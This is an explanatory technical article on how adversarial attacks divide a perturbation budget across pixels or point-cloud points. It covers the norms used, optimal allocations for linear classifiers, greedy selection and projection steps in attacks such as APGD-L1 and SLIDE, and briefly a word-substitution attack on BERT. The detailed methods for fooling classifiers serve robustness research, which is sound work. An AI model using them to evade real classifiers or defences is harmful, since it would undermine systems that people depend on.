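# How adversarial attacks divide a fixed perturbation budget across the points of an input

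## What a perturbation budget is and why its division matters

An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input so that a trained classifier assigns it to the wrong class. Researchers use these attacks to measure how robust a classifier is. They have to limit the change, because otherwise an attacker could turn a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog and claim a success. The limit on the total change is called the perturbation budget, and an attack can divide it in different ways among the pixels of an image or the points of a three-dimensional scan.

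Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term *adversarial example* for an input altered in this way in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They reported that a change too small to see could alter a network's prediction for a test image, and that the altered images were often hard for other networks to classify, including networks trained on different images.

### Scores, margin and gradient

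A classifier takes an input $x$, which is a list of numbers, and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey image of $h$ by $w$ pixels as $hw$ brightness values between 0 and 1, and a colour image as $3hw$ values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An input point is a part of this list that an attack can change, which is a single colour value in some attacks and a whole pixel in others.

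The margin is the score of the true class $y$ minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(x)$$

The perturbation $\delta$ is the changed input minus the original. An attack succeeds when $m(x+\delta)$ falls below zero, $\delta$ stays within the budget, and every value of $x+\delta$ stays in its valid range (for example, a pixel cannot be brighter than white).

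To decide how to divide the budget, many attacks start from the gradient of the margin, or of a related loss, with respect to the input. For each input point, the gradient gives the rate at which the margin changes when that point alone changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all these rates. The rates are strictly valid only for tiny changes, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks behave enough like linear functions for the gradient to remain useful for larger ones. They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by moving every value of a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, observed that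 adversarial perturbations correlate less with the original gradient as they grow, which is a good reason to take many small steps and recompute the gradient along the way.

### Four measures of the total

Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels with the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.2). A classifier labels it correctly with a margin of 0.45, and the gradient of the margin is (−1, 0.1, 0.5, −0.1). Brightening the first pixel therefore lowers the margin quickly, and darkening the third lowers it half as quickly. Changes to the other two pixels have little effect on it.

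An attacker raises the first pixel by 0.3 and lowers the third by 0.4, so that $\delta = (0.3, 0, -0.4, 0)$. There are four usual ways to say how large this perturbation is:

- L0 is the number of changed points, here 2.
- L1 is the sum of the changes regardless of sign, 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$.
- L-infinity is the largest single change, 0.4.

If the gradient stayed constant over the whole distance, the margin would drop by 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, to −0.05, and the attack would succeed. The table compares this perturbation with three others that have the same L1 total.

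| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.05 |
| (+0.7, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.25 |
| (0, 0, 0, +0.7) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | +0.38 |
| (+0.175, −0.175, −0.175, +0.175) | 4 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.175 | +0.15 |

Putting the whole 0.7 on the first pixel and putting it on the fourth come out the same on every measure, yet one of these attacks succeeds easily and the other barely moves the margin. None of the four measures depends on where the change sits. The even spread pushes every pixel in the right direction and still fails, because half of the total goes to pixels with little influence. (With a different gradient the ranking would differ; for a linear classifier the best division has an exact solution under each measure.)

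An L0 budget limits how many points an attacker can change, but each of those points can change as far as the valid range allows. An L-infinity budget caps the change to each point separately, so all points can reach the limit at once, and changing one point less does not allow another to change more. Only under L0, L1 and L2 do the points share a budget that the attacker can reallocate among them, though an attacker limited by L-infinity can still choose to leave some points unchanged.

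The usual sizes of these budgets are not equivalent either. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses reference budgets of 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. An attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an L1 size of about 96, eight times the L1 budget, and an L2 size of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget.

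The same L1 total can change a real image in very different ways. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) uses an L1 budget of 4 on CIFAR-10. That budget can take four colour values from zero to full intensity or, spread evenly, change all 3,072 values in an image by a third of one 8-bit step each.

They then ran an established L1 attack, APGD-L1, with and without a cap on the change to any single colour value, giving the uncapped run the same total change that the capped run had used. On ImageNet photographs, the median largest change was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it. Effective support is the squared L1 total divided by the squared L2 length. In the four-pixel example, it is 1 for the single-pixel changes and 4 for the even spread. On ImageNet, its median was 215 colour values without the cap and 1,770 with it. The contrast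 was milder on CIFAR-10, where the largest change was 0.306 without the cap and 0.063 with it. The comparison covers only images on which the capped attack had succeeded, and the uncapped attack, using the same total, also succeeded on at least 96.9% of them.

The flatter perturbation is not necessarily harder to see. A distance limit describes what the attacker may do, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating it as a complete theory of perceptual similarity.

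### What the attacker is after, and what the attacker can see

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, sort attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack looks for the perturbation that does the most damage within a given limit $\varepsilon$. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes any misclassification at all:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad m(x+\delta) < 0$$

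In the four-pixel example, a fixed-budget attack with an L1 limit of 0.7 could stop at (+0.7, 0, 0, 0), where the margin is −0.25. A minimum-norm attack would continue, reducing the change to the first pixel until little more than 0.45 remained. Reducing changes is therefore part of what a minimum-norm attack does, while a fixed-budget attack benefits from it only if the freed budget has more effect on other pixels.

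Minimum-norm attacks also give more information per run, because they return a distance for every image, and these distances show what share of images the model still classifies correctly at any budget. Scionis and colleagues argue for reporting the whole curve of this share against the budget, because the curves of different models cross. When they varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of their 20 defended models moved at least five places in the ranking. They add that a model that withstands changes spread over the whole input may be much weaker against changes to a few points.

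The attacks described so far assume that the attacker can compute the model's gradients, which researchers call white-box access. Black-box attackers cannot. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, they see only the model's predictions or class probabilities. They have to find out which points matter by trying changes, or compute gradients on a substitute model and hope that the attack also works on the original. White-box attacks are usually harder to withstand. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained for robustness kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against weaker black-box attacks.

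Some papers also use "budget" to mean the number of queries or the computing time allowed to an attack, which is separate from the size of the perturbation. Cinà and colleagues count every forward or backward pass through the model as a query, because attacks with the same number of steps can require very different amounts of computation. Hou, Gao and Liu (2026), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, hold computation fixed and save some of it by recomputing only selected layers of the network at each step. A longer search can help an attack make better use of the same perturbation budget. With the L1 limit unchanged at 20, Shirian and colleagues raised the success rate of APGD-L1 on 700 ImageNet images from 88.7% to 92.4% by running it five times with different random seeds and keeping the best result.

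### Points in space instead of pixels

A point cloud, such as a laser scanner produces, represents an object by a set of points on its surface. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, write it as $N$ points with three coordinates each. These points have only a position, so an attack perturbs them by moving them, whereas it perturbs a pixel by changing its brightness. The perturbation at each point is therefore a small displacement with a length and a direction, and an L0 budget limits how many points move.

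*PointNet* (2016), which introduced a network that reads such sets directly, lists properties that distinguish them from images. The points have no order, so shuffling them must not affect the classification. Neighbouring points form local structure. Rotating or shifting all the points together does not change what the object is.

Because of these properties, the length of a perturbation doesn't fully capture how much it changes a shape. If all 1,024 points shift by 0.01 in the same direction, the L2 length of the perturbation is 0.32, although the shape has not changed. Moving a single point 0.32 off the surface uses as much of the budget, and that point may stand out as a stray dot. Attacks on point clouds often supplement the budget with measures of shape to address this problem, which has no close equivalent in pixel attacks.

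### Test sets, trained defences and measures of success

Most of the evidence on image attacks comes from three datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with 10,000 test images each. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers often use only a sample because attacking it takes a lot of computation. Shirian and colleagues used one image per class, and ResNet-50, a standard network, classified 766 of the 1,000 correctly. One percentage point of attack success is then fewer than eight images, so small differences between attacks on ImageNet should be treated with some caution.

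ModelNet40, the standard collection for point clouds, contains 12,311 computer-made models of objects in 40 categories. *Deep Unsupervised Learning of 3D Point Clouds* (2019) gives the split as 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Chen and colleagues sample 1,024 points from each model and scale them to fit a unit cube.

How much an attack achieves also depends on whether the classifier has had adversarial training, that is, training on attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this early on with handwritten digits and cut the error rate under their attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its usual form:

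$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner part is the attack, which searches the allowed set $S$ for the perturbation that maximizes the loss $L$. The outer part adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make that loss small. The network is therefore trained against one kind of budget and may not withstand attacks that use another.

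Adversarial training helps models resist attacks but lowers their accuracy on unattacked images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the models classified an average of 53.4% of the images correctly under attack, and the best model classified 75.3% correctly. On unattacked images, their accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture.

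These percentages are robust accuracies, meaning the share of all test inputs that the classifier gets right both without and under attack. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy equals the accuracy on unattacked inputs multiplied by one minus the success rate. For an adversarially trained ImageNet model that classified 731 of 1,000 images correctly, Shirian and colleagues report a success rate of 20.8%, which leaves a robust accuracy of about 58%. Cinà and colleagues instead define the success rate over all inputs and count images the model had wrong from the start as successes, so by their definition the same attack would have a success rate of 42%.

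How well both measures describe the classifier depends on the attack. If an attack fails on an image, the image may be safe or the attack may have divided its budget badly, and the robust accuracy is the same either way. Chen and colleagues argue that the usual attacks on point clouds divide the budget badly because they apply one update rule to all points, although some points contribute far more to the classification than others.

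A fixed-budget attack that changes the wrong points can fail where a better division of the same budget would have succeeded, making the classifier look more robust than it is. A minimum-norm attack that changes the wrong points may still succeed, but with a larger perturbation than necessary.

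## The best division of a budget for a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes the score of each class as a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The margin of one class over a rival therefore has the same gradient at every input, and this gradient gives the exact effect of a change of any size. A short calculation then gives the best division of any budget, and many attacks on neural networks use the result.

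Let $g_i$ be the amount by which the margin falls when input point $i$ rises by one unit, which is the gradient of the margin with its sign reversed. A perturbation $\delta$ lowers the margin by

$$G(\delta) = \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

and the attacker wants this gain to be as large as the budget permits. With more than two classes, the attacker solves the problem once for each rival class and keeps the best answer. Each change should have the same sign as $g_i$, since a change in the other direction would raise the margin. That leaves only the sizes to choose, and for those only the absolute values $|g_i|$ matter. The examples below use four points with $g = (4, 3, 1, 0.5)$.

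### One solution for each norm

Under an L-infinity budget $\varepsilon$, the best attack moves every point to the limit: $\delta_i = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(g_i)$. The fourth point changes as much as the first, although it has an eighth of the influence. Attacks on neural networks come close to this pattern. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) ran a standard gradient attack to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 8/255. Most of the changes ended at plus or minus 8/255.

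Under an L1 budget, a unit of change uses the same amount of the budget at every point, so the best attack puts the whole budget on the point with the largest $|g_i|$. If that largest value is 4, a budget of 2 gains 2 × 4 = 8. If several points tie for the largest value, any split among them is equally good.

An L2 budget makes concentration expensive, because doubling the change at a point quadruples its share of the squared total. The best perturbation is proportional to $g$:

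$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the gain to $\|g\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$, a value reached only when $\delta$ points in the direction of $g$. With a budget of 1, the four changes are about 0.78, 0.59, 0.20 and 0.10, and the gain is $\sqrt{26.25} \approx 5.12$. Putting the whole budget on the first point would gain 4. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) lists these three solutions as the usual step directions of gradient attacks.

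Under an L0 budget of $k$, changing point $i$ gains the attacker $|g_i| r_i$, where $r_i$ is how far the point can move in the helpful direction within its valid range. The attacker changes the $k$ points with the largest products. These are guaranteed to be the points with the largest $|g_i|$ only if $r_i$ is the same for every point.

L1 and L2 belong to a family of norms, $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. For any $p$ between 1 and infinity, the best perturbation is

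$$\delta_i = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(g_i) \left( \frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q} \right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

and it gains $\varepsilon \|g\|_q$. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) takes the same direction from an older result about the nearest point on a plane. The reasoning behind it is that, at the best division, a little extra budget must buy the same gain at every point. Increasing a change of size $a_i$ uses up budget in proportion to $a_i^{p-1}$, so $|g_i| / a_i^{p-1}$ has to be equal everywhere. The sizes are then proportional to $|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}$, and $1/(p-1)$ is the same number as $q-1$.

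The table gives the share of the total change that each point receives in the example.

| $p$ | Point 1 ($g$ = 4) | Point 2 ($g$ = 3) | Point 3 ($g$ = 1) | Point 4 ($g$ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 71.7% | 27.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 61.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 47.1% | 35.3% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| infinity | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A minimum-norm attack on a linear classifier uses the same directions and stops when the gain equals the margin, which takes a budget of $m(x) / \|g\|_q$. In the example, a margin of 4 takes a budget of 1 under L1, 0.78 under L2 and 0.47 under L-infinity. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) likewise shows that the smallest change that alters a linear model's decision can always be made by changing one coordinate under L1, or by moving towards a corner of the allowed cube under L-infinity.

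### What p does to attacks on real networks

By this formula, perturbations should become steadily more concentrated as $p$ falls towards 1. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on nine image classifiers and four datasets, with $p$ between 1 and 2. To compare equally effective attacks, they chose the budget for each value of $p$ that cut a model's accuracy to a third of its normal level. They measured sparsity with two indices of how unevenly a perturbation is spread over the image, including the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. They used three measures of smoothness, including how little a perturbation changes when it is blurred.

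Smoothness rose with $p$ up to about 1.4 and then levelled off. Sparsity mostly fell as $p$ rose, as the formula predicts, but it peaked near $p = 1.3$ rather than at $p = 1$. Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change of algorithm. They used APGD-L1 at $p = 1$ and Auto-Frank-Wolfe from $p = 1.01$ upward. Auto-Frank-Wolfe is an attack from *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) that repeatedly solves the linear problem at the current input. The switch can explain a jump between 1 and 1.01, but not why sparsity on adversarially trained models was higher at 1.3 than at 1.01, since both values used Auto-Frank-Wolfe. One possible reason is that the exponent $1/(p-1)$ is 100 at $p = 1.01$, so a point whose gradient is 10% larger receives almost 14,000 times as much change. Small shifts in the gradient can then make each step change different points, which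 would make the total change less sparse.

They recommend values of $p$ between 1.3 and 1.5 as the best compromise, near 1.3 for convolutional networks and somewhat higher for most transformers. The recommendation depends on rescaling all five measures to the same range and choosing the $p$ that maximizes the worst of them. They did not ask people which perturbations they noticed.

### Caps, and why filling in order is optimal

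An attacker usually cannot put a whole L1 budget on one point. A pixel with brightness 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, and some attack settings add a per-point cap. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, allow every perturbation that satisfies

$$x + \delta \in [0,1]^D, \qquad |\delta_i| \le E_i, \qquad \frac{1}{D} \sum_i |\delta_i| \le b$$

where $D$ is the number of colour values, $E_i$ is the cap on value $i$ and $b$ is the largest average change. They set $b$ to 4/255 and use caps of around 12/255, so the budget is enough to move about a third of the values to their caps.

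Let $u_i$ be the largest change that both the cap and the valid range allow at point $i$ in the helpful direction. The best division under an L1 budget fills the points in order of $|g_i|$, each up to $u_i$, until the budget runs out. With a budget of 2 in the four-point example:

| Cap on each point | Best sizes | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 8 |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 7 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4.25 |

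With a cap of 0.5, all four points are full, and the solution is the same as under an L-infinity budget of 0.5.

To prove that this order is optimal, suppose a division leaves room at point $i$ and puts some change on point $j$, where $|g_i| > |g_j|$. Moving a small enough amount $t$ from $j$ to $i$ keeps the total the same, breaks no cap, and raises the gain by $t(|g_i| - |g_j|)$, so a best division contains no such pair. A best division also leaves no budget unused while a useful point has room. Apart from ties, only filling in order meets both conditions. This is the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods, taking the most valuable per kilogram first.

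Croce and Hein prove the same rule for limits set by the image range. They also calculate that, if the colour values were uniformly random, the best step under an L1 budget of $\varepsilon$ would change more than $2\varepsilon$ of them on average. At their CIFAR-10 budget of 12, that is more than 24 of the 3,072 values, whereas the best step without range limits changes one.

An attacker has to include the caps in the calculation from the start. If an attacker with a budget of 2 and a cap of 1 solves the uncapped problem and then cuts the result to the cap, only the first point changes, by 1. The gain is 4 instead of 7, and half the budget goes unused. According to *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, earlier Frank-Wolfe attacks treated the image range this way. For $p$ above 1, the correct solution holds some points at their caps and divides the rest of the budget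 among the others in the proportions given by the formula.

Changes at some points may also be easier to see than at others. If each unit of change at point $i$ is weighted by its visibility $w_i$, the budget becomes $\sum_i w_i |\delta_i| \le B$. Each unit of budget then adds a gain of $|g_i| / w_i$, and the same proof shows that the attacker should change points up to their caps, starting with the largest ratio. Suppose the first point in the example has weight 5, the others have weight 1, and every cap is 1. With a budget of 2, the attacker should change the second and third points, for a gain of 4. Using the budget on the first point, which has the largest gradient, would allow a change of only 0.4 and a gain of 1.6.

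Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, use this ratio. They set the penalty for changing a pixel to one divided by the standard deviation of the brightness in a small square around it, because people notice changes more easily in uniform areas than in busy ones. Their attack changes the 20 pixels with the highest ratios by 0.01 each, recomputes the ratios and repeats.

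The proof requires that a change can have any size up to its cap. If points must change fully or not at all and use different amounts of the budget, choosing them in order of gain per unit of budget may not give the best division. With a budget of 2, a change that uses 1 and gains 3 has a better ratio than one that uses 2 and gains 5, but making it first leaves too little budget for the other. This problem does not arise under a plain L0 budget, because every point uses the same amount.

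### Scores for ranking points

An importance score estimates how much changing an input point would help the attack. The simplest is the absolute gradient $|g_i|$. A colour pixel has three gradients, one for each colour value, which attacks combine in slightly different ways. *GreedyPixel* (2025) adds up their absolute values. Shirian and Vadaei take the mean instead, which doesn't change the ranking, but they use the gradient of the true class's score rather than the margin, and compute it once at the original image. Their score doesn't include the rival class, so a pixel can receive a high importance even if changing it lowers both classes' scores equally and leaves the margin unchanged.

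For attacks that change whole pixels, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) defines two scores that take account of how far a pixel can move or has already moved. The add score is the predicted gain from changing a new pixel $i$ as far as possible in the helpful direction:

$$\Phi_i = \sum_c |g_{ic}| \, r_{ic}$$

Here $c$ runs over the colour values, and $r_{ic}$ is the room that each of them has. The drop score is the predicted contribution of a pixel $j$ that the attack has already changed:

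$$\kappa_j = \sum_c g_{jc} \, \delta_{jc}$$

Both use the gradient at the current, partly changed input.

A pixel with larger gradients can have a lower add score if its values have less room to change. Take a pixel with red, green and blue values (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and $g = (5, -1, 2)$. Its absolute gradients sum to 8, but red can rise by only 0.1, so the add score is 0.5 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.7. A second pixel with values (0.1, 0.5, 0.5) and $g = (2, 1, 1)$ has a gradient sum of only 4 but an add score of 2.8.

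For a linear classifier, both scores are exact, and replacing pixel $j$ with pixel $i$ gains $\Phi_i - \kappa_j$. An attack limited to $k$ pixels has found the best set once no replacement has a positive gain. For a neural network, the scores are only predictions, and the drop score is often more reliable. It can become negative, which means a change that once helped the attack now seems to hurt it.

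### Where the linear solution fails

The gradient of a neural network changes as the input changes. Suppose the first point in the four-point example stops having any effect once it has changed by 0.5. An attacker who puts the whole L1 budget of 2 on it gains 2 instead of the predicted 8. An attacker who moves in small steps and recomputes the gradient notices that the effect has stopped, puts the remaining 1.5 on the second point, and gains 6.5.

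*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds this error for a single pixel. If $\lambda_i$ limits how fast the gradient can change as pixel $i$ moves, then the true effect of changing the pixel differs from the prediction by at most $\lambda_i C / 2$, where $C$ is the number of colour values per pixel. A change is certain to help only if its add score exceeds this bound. Two add scores are certain to be in the right order only if they differ by more than the sum of the two pixels' error bounds. Because a pixel can move across its whole range, the error does not become small the way it would for a tiny step.

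The linear solution fits some networks better than others. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) measured how far a network's response departs from the linear prediction as the L2 distance from an image grows. Adversarially trained networks stayed much closer to linear than normally trained ones. Because this result concerns perturbations of limited L2 size, it does not show that the prediction holds when a pixel changes completely.

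Points can also interact. Let two points start at 0 and rise to at most 1, and let the margin be

$$m = 0.5 - \max(0, \; \delta_1 + \delta_2 - 1)$$

In a network with a single hidden unit, raising either point alone to 1 can leave the margin at 0.5, while raising both lowers it to −0.5 and the attack succeeds. Both gradients are zero at the original input, so both add scores are also zero, and the gradient gives no indication that raising both points would work.

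It is less clear how often such strong interactions occur in practice. At the inputs that *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* examined, the true effect of swapping two pixels correlated at 0.95 or higher with the sum of the true effects of removing one and adding the other. Interactions within those pairs were therefore mild, and most of the error came from using the gradient to predict the effect of each full pixel change. However, the test covered only pairs, and a successful attack may depend on interactions among larger groups.

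### When greedy selection has a guarantee

A greedy attack adds whichever point gains most at that moment, then repeats. Let $F(S)$ be the gain from changing the points in a set $S$. $F$ is submodular if a point never gains more when added to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it:

$$F(A \cup \{e\}) - F(A) \;\ge\; F(B \cup \{e\}) - F(B) \qquad \text{for } A \subseteq B, \; e \notin B$$

In other words, returns diminish. For a linear classifier the two sides are equal, and greedy selection finds the best set.

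If $F$ is submodular and adding a point never reduces it, greedy selection of $k$ points achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. At any step, adding all the points of the best set would close the gap between the current gain and the best gain. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of those points separately sum to at least this gap, so at least one of the points closes $1/k$ of it or more. The greedy choice gains at least as much as that point, so after $k$ steps the gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the best gain, which is less than $1/e$ of it.

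The guarantee covers the gain but does not ensure a successful attack. If the margin is 1 and the best set would gain 1.2, greedy selection may gain only 0.76 and fail. If greedy selection gains less than 63% of the margin, then no set of $k$ points can succeed, but this conclusion holds only for a classifier known to satisfy the condition.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved submodularity for some text-classification networks under simplifying assumptions, but it does not hold for networks in general. Moon and colleagues give a counterexample with two pixels, each at −1 or +1. Switching the second pixel to +1 raises the loss by 0.57 if the first is at −1, and by 1.43 if the first is at +1. Their classifier is linear, so its score falls by 2 in both cases, and the difference in loss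 comes from the logarithm in the loss function. If the attack measured the margin instead, the switch would have the same effect in both cases.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, changed words in a film review to make BERT, a language model trained here to judge sentiment, rate it as negative. One substitution raised the probability of "negative" by 2.92 millionths on its own and by 4.77 millionths after another substitution. The relative increases were 12% and 18%, so the other substitution did make this one more effective.

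Greedy selection has a weaker guarantee when returns grow only moderately. The submodularity ratio $\gamma$ is the lowest value, over all relevant sets, of the sum of the points' separate gains divided by their joint gain. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* applies a known result that greedy selection then achieves at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best gain, which is 39% for a ratio of 0.5. It also shows that the guaranteed ratio is higher for classifiers that curve less, so greedy attacks have stronger guarantees against them. In the example where two points help only together, the separate gains are zero, so the ratio is zero and there is no guarantee.

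Greedy selection can fail if that example has a third point that lowers the margin by 0.1 on its own and the attacker can change two points. It takes the third point first, because neither of the others lowers the margin alone. Adding either of them then has no effect, and the margin stays at 0.4. If the greedy attack uses its second change on point 1 anyway, exchanging the third point for point 2 completes the pair and the attack succeeds. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' experiments on text, a search that could add, delete and exchange substitutions consistently had higher success rates than one that could only add them.

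## Moving a continuous budget during the attack

An attack on a neural network has to start with some division of the budget and correct it as the gradient changes. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a step that helps the attack, even if the perturbation then exceeds the budget, and then replaces the result with the nearest perturbation within the budget. Under an L1 budget, this projection reduces the change at some points, so a step can increase it at others without raising the total.

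### The soft threshold

Suppose a step produces the perturbation $v = (1.5, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1)$ and the budget is 2. The changes add up to 2.8, so the attack has to remove 0.8. It could multiply every change by 2/2.8, which gives about (1.07, 0.64, 0.21, 0.07). This fits the budget, but another perturbation that fits is closer to $v$ in Euclidean distance.

To find the closest, let $w_i$ be the size of the change that remains at point $i$. The signs stay as they are, because reversing one would only increase the distance. The attack then has to solve

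$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{2} \sum_i (|v_i| - w_i)^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_i w_i \le \varepsilon, \quad w_i \ge 0$$

Taking a little more from point $i$ raises this sum at the rate $|v_i| - w_i$, which is the amount already taken from it. If one point had lost more than another that still had some change left, the attack could reduce the distance by giving a little back to the first and taking it from the other. At the solution, every point that keeps some change has therefore lost the same amount $\tau$, and any point that had less than $\tau$ has lost everything:

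$$w_i = \max(0, \; |v_i| - \tau)$$

This rule is the soft threshold, and $\tau$ is the value at which the remaining sizes add up to the budget. In the example, taking 0.2 from each of the four points would remove 0.8, but the last point's size is only 0.1. That point drops to zero, and the other three lose (2.7 − 2)/3 ≈ 0.23 each, which leaves about (1.27, 0.67, 0.07, 0).

The threshold moves budget between points over several steps. Suppose the perturbation (1, 0.6, 0.4, 0) already uses the whole budget of 2, and the next step adds 0.3 to the second point and 0.3 to the fourth. Projection then subtracts 0.15 from every point, leaving (0.85, 0.75, 0.25, 0.15). The second and fourth points have each gained 0.15, and the first and third have each lost 0.15. If the attack repeats the step twice more, the third point falls to zero.

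The threshold depends only on the sizes of the changes, not on the gradient. In this example the first point loses as much as the third, even if the first contributes far more to the attack. The attack relies on later steps to restore any change that should not have been removed.

### Projecting onto the budget and the pixel range together

With a limit $u_i$ on the change at each point, from a per-point cap or from the valid range of the pixel, the same argument gives

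$$w_i = \max(0, \; \min(|v_i| - \tau, \; u_i))$$

If every limit in the example is 1, the right threshold is 0.1 and the result is (1, 0.8, 0.2, 0). Its limit lowers the first point by 0.5, so the others give up less than before. As $\tau$ rises, the total falls in straight segments, so Croce and Hein find the threshold by sorting the values of $\tau$ where the slope changes and going through them until the total matches the budget. This takes about as long as projection without the limits.

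Earlier L1 attacks projected onto the budget first and then cut each pixel back to its valid range. In the example, that turns (1.27, 0.67, 0.07, 0) into (1, 0.67, 0.07, 0), which uses only 1.73 of the budget of 2. Croce and Hein prove that this order never uses more of the budget than joint projection, and under mild conditions uses less. In their simulated steps on random images, projecting and then cutting left the perturbation far below the budget when a step changed fewer than about 50 values, whereas joint projection kept it at the limit. On two CIFAR-10 networks, joint projection strengthened almost every attack they tried, including older attacks that they had not otherwise changed.

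Cutting first and projecting afterwards causes fewer problems. In the example, it gives about (0.93, 0.83, 0.23, 0.03), which uses the whole budget but is slightly further from $v$ than the joint solution. Shirian and Vadaei use this order in the attack described below. When they replaced it with exact projection, the success rate changed by at most 0.4 percentage points on each of three datasets.

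### How many values to change in one step

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) points out that attacking a neural network with the linear solution for an L1 budget is slow, because each step changes only one value. The paper's attack, SLIDE, changes every value whose absolute gradient is above a chosen percentile. It moves these values by equal amounts in the direction of the gradient's sign, then projects the perturbation onto the L1 budget. It also skips any value already at 0 or 1 if the step would push it out of range.

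At SLIDE's usual setting, the 99th percentile, each step changes about 1% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image, or 31 of 3,072. Croce and Hein tried five settings between 0.1% and 10% on twelve networks. The usual 1% was the most effective on eight of them, 3% on three and 0.1% on one. A poor setting can make a network look far more robust. On one network, the robust accuracy was 48.8% when each step changed 1% of the values, 60.9% at 0.1% and 74.1% at 10%.

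Croce and Hein's L1-APGD attack adjusts the number of values it changes per step as it runs. It first changes a fifth of all values at each step, with a step as large as the whole budget. On CIFAR-10, with the usual budget of 12, that moves 614 values by about 0.02 each. After every 4% of the iterations, the attack counts how many values the best perturbation so far has changed, and it sets the number for the following steps to two thirds of that count. It therefore explores many values early on and later refines the changes at a few. Towards the end, the steps change about 24 values on average, close to the linear calculation's prediction for random images.

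L1-APGD uses the same count to set the step size. If the count has hardly fallen since the last check, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of a tenth of the budget. If the count is still falling, the attack returns to the full step size and restarts from the best perturbation it has found.

Croce and Hein also let the attack exceed the final budget at first. It spends 30% of its iterations with three times that budget, 30% with twice that budget and the rest with the final budget, projecting the perturbation onto the smaller allowed set at each change. The best perturbations tend to lie at the edges and corners of the final set, which small steps rarely reach. These points lie inside the larger sets, so the attack can reach that region more easily before the budget shrinks.

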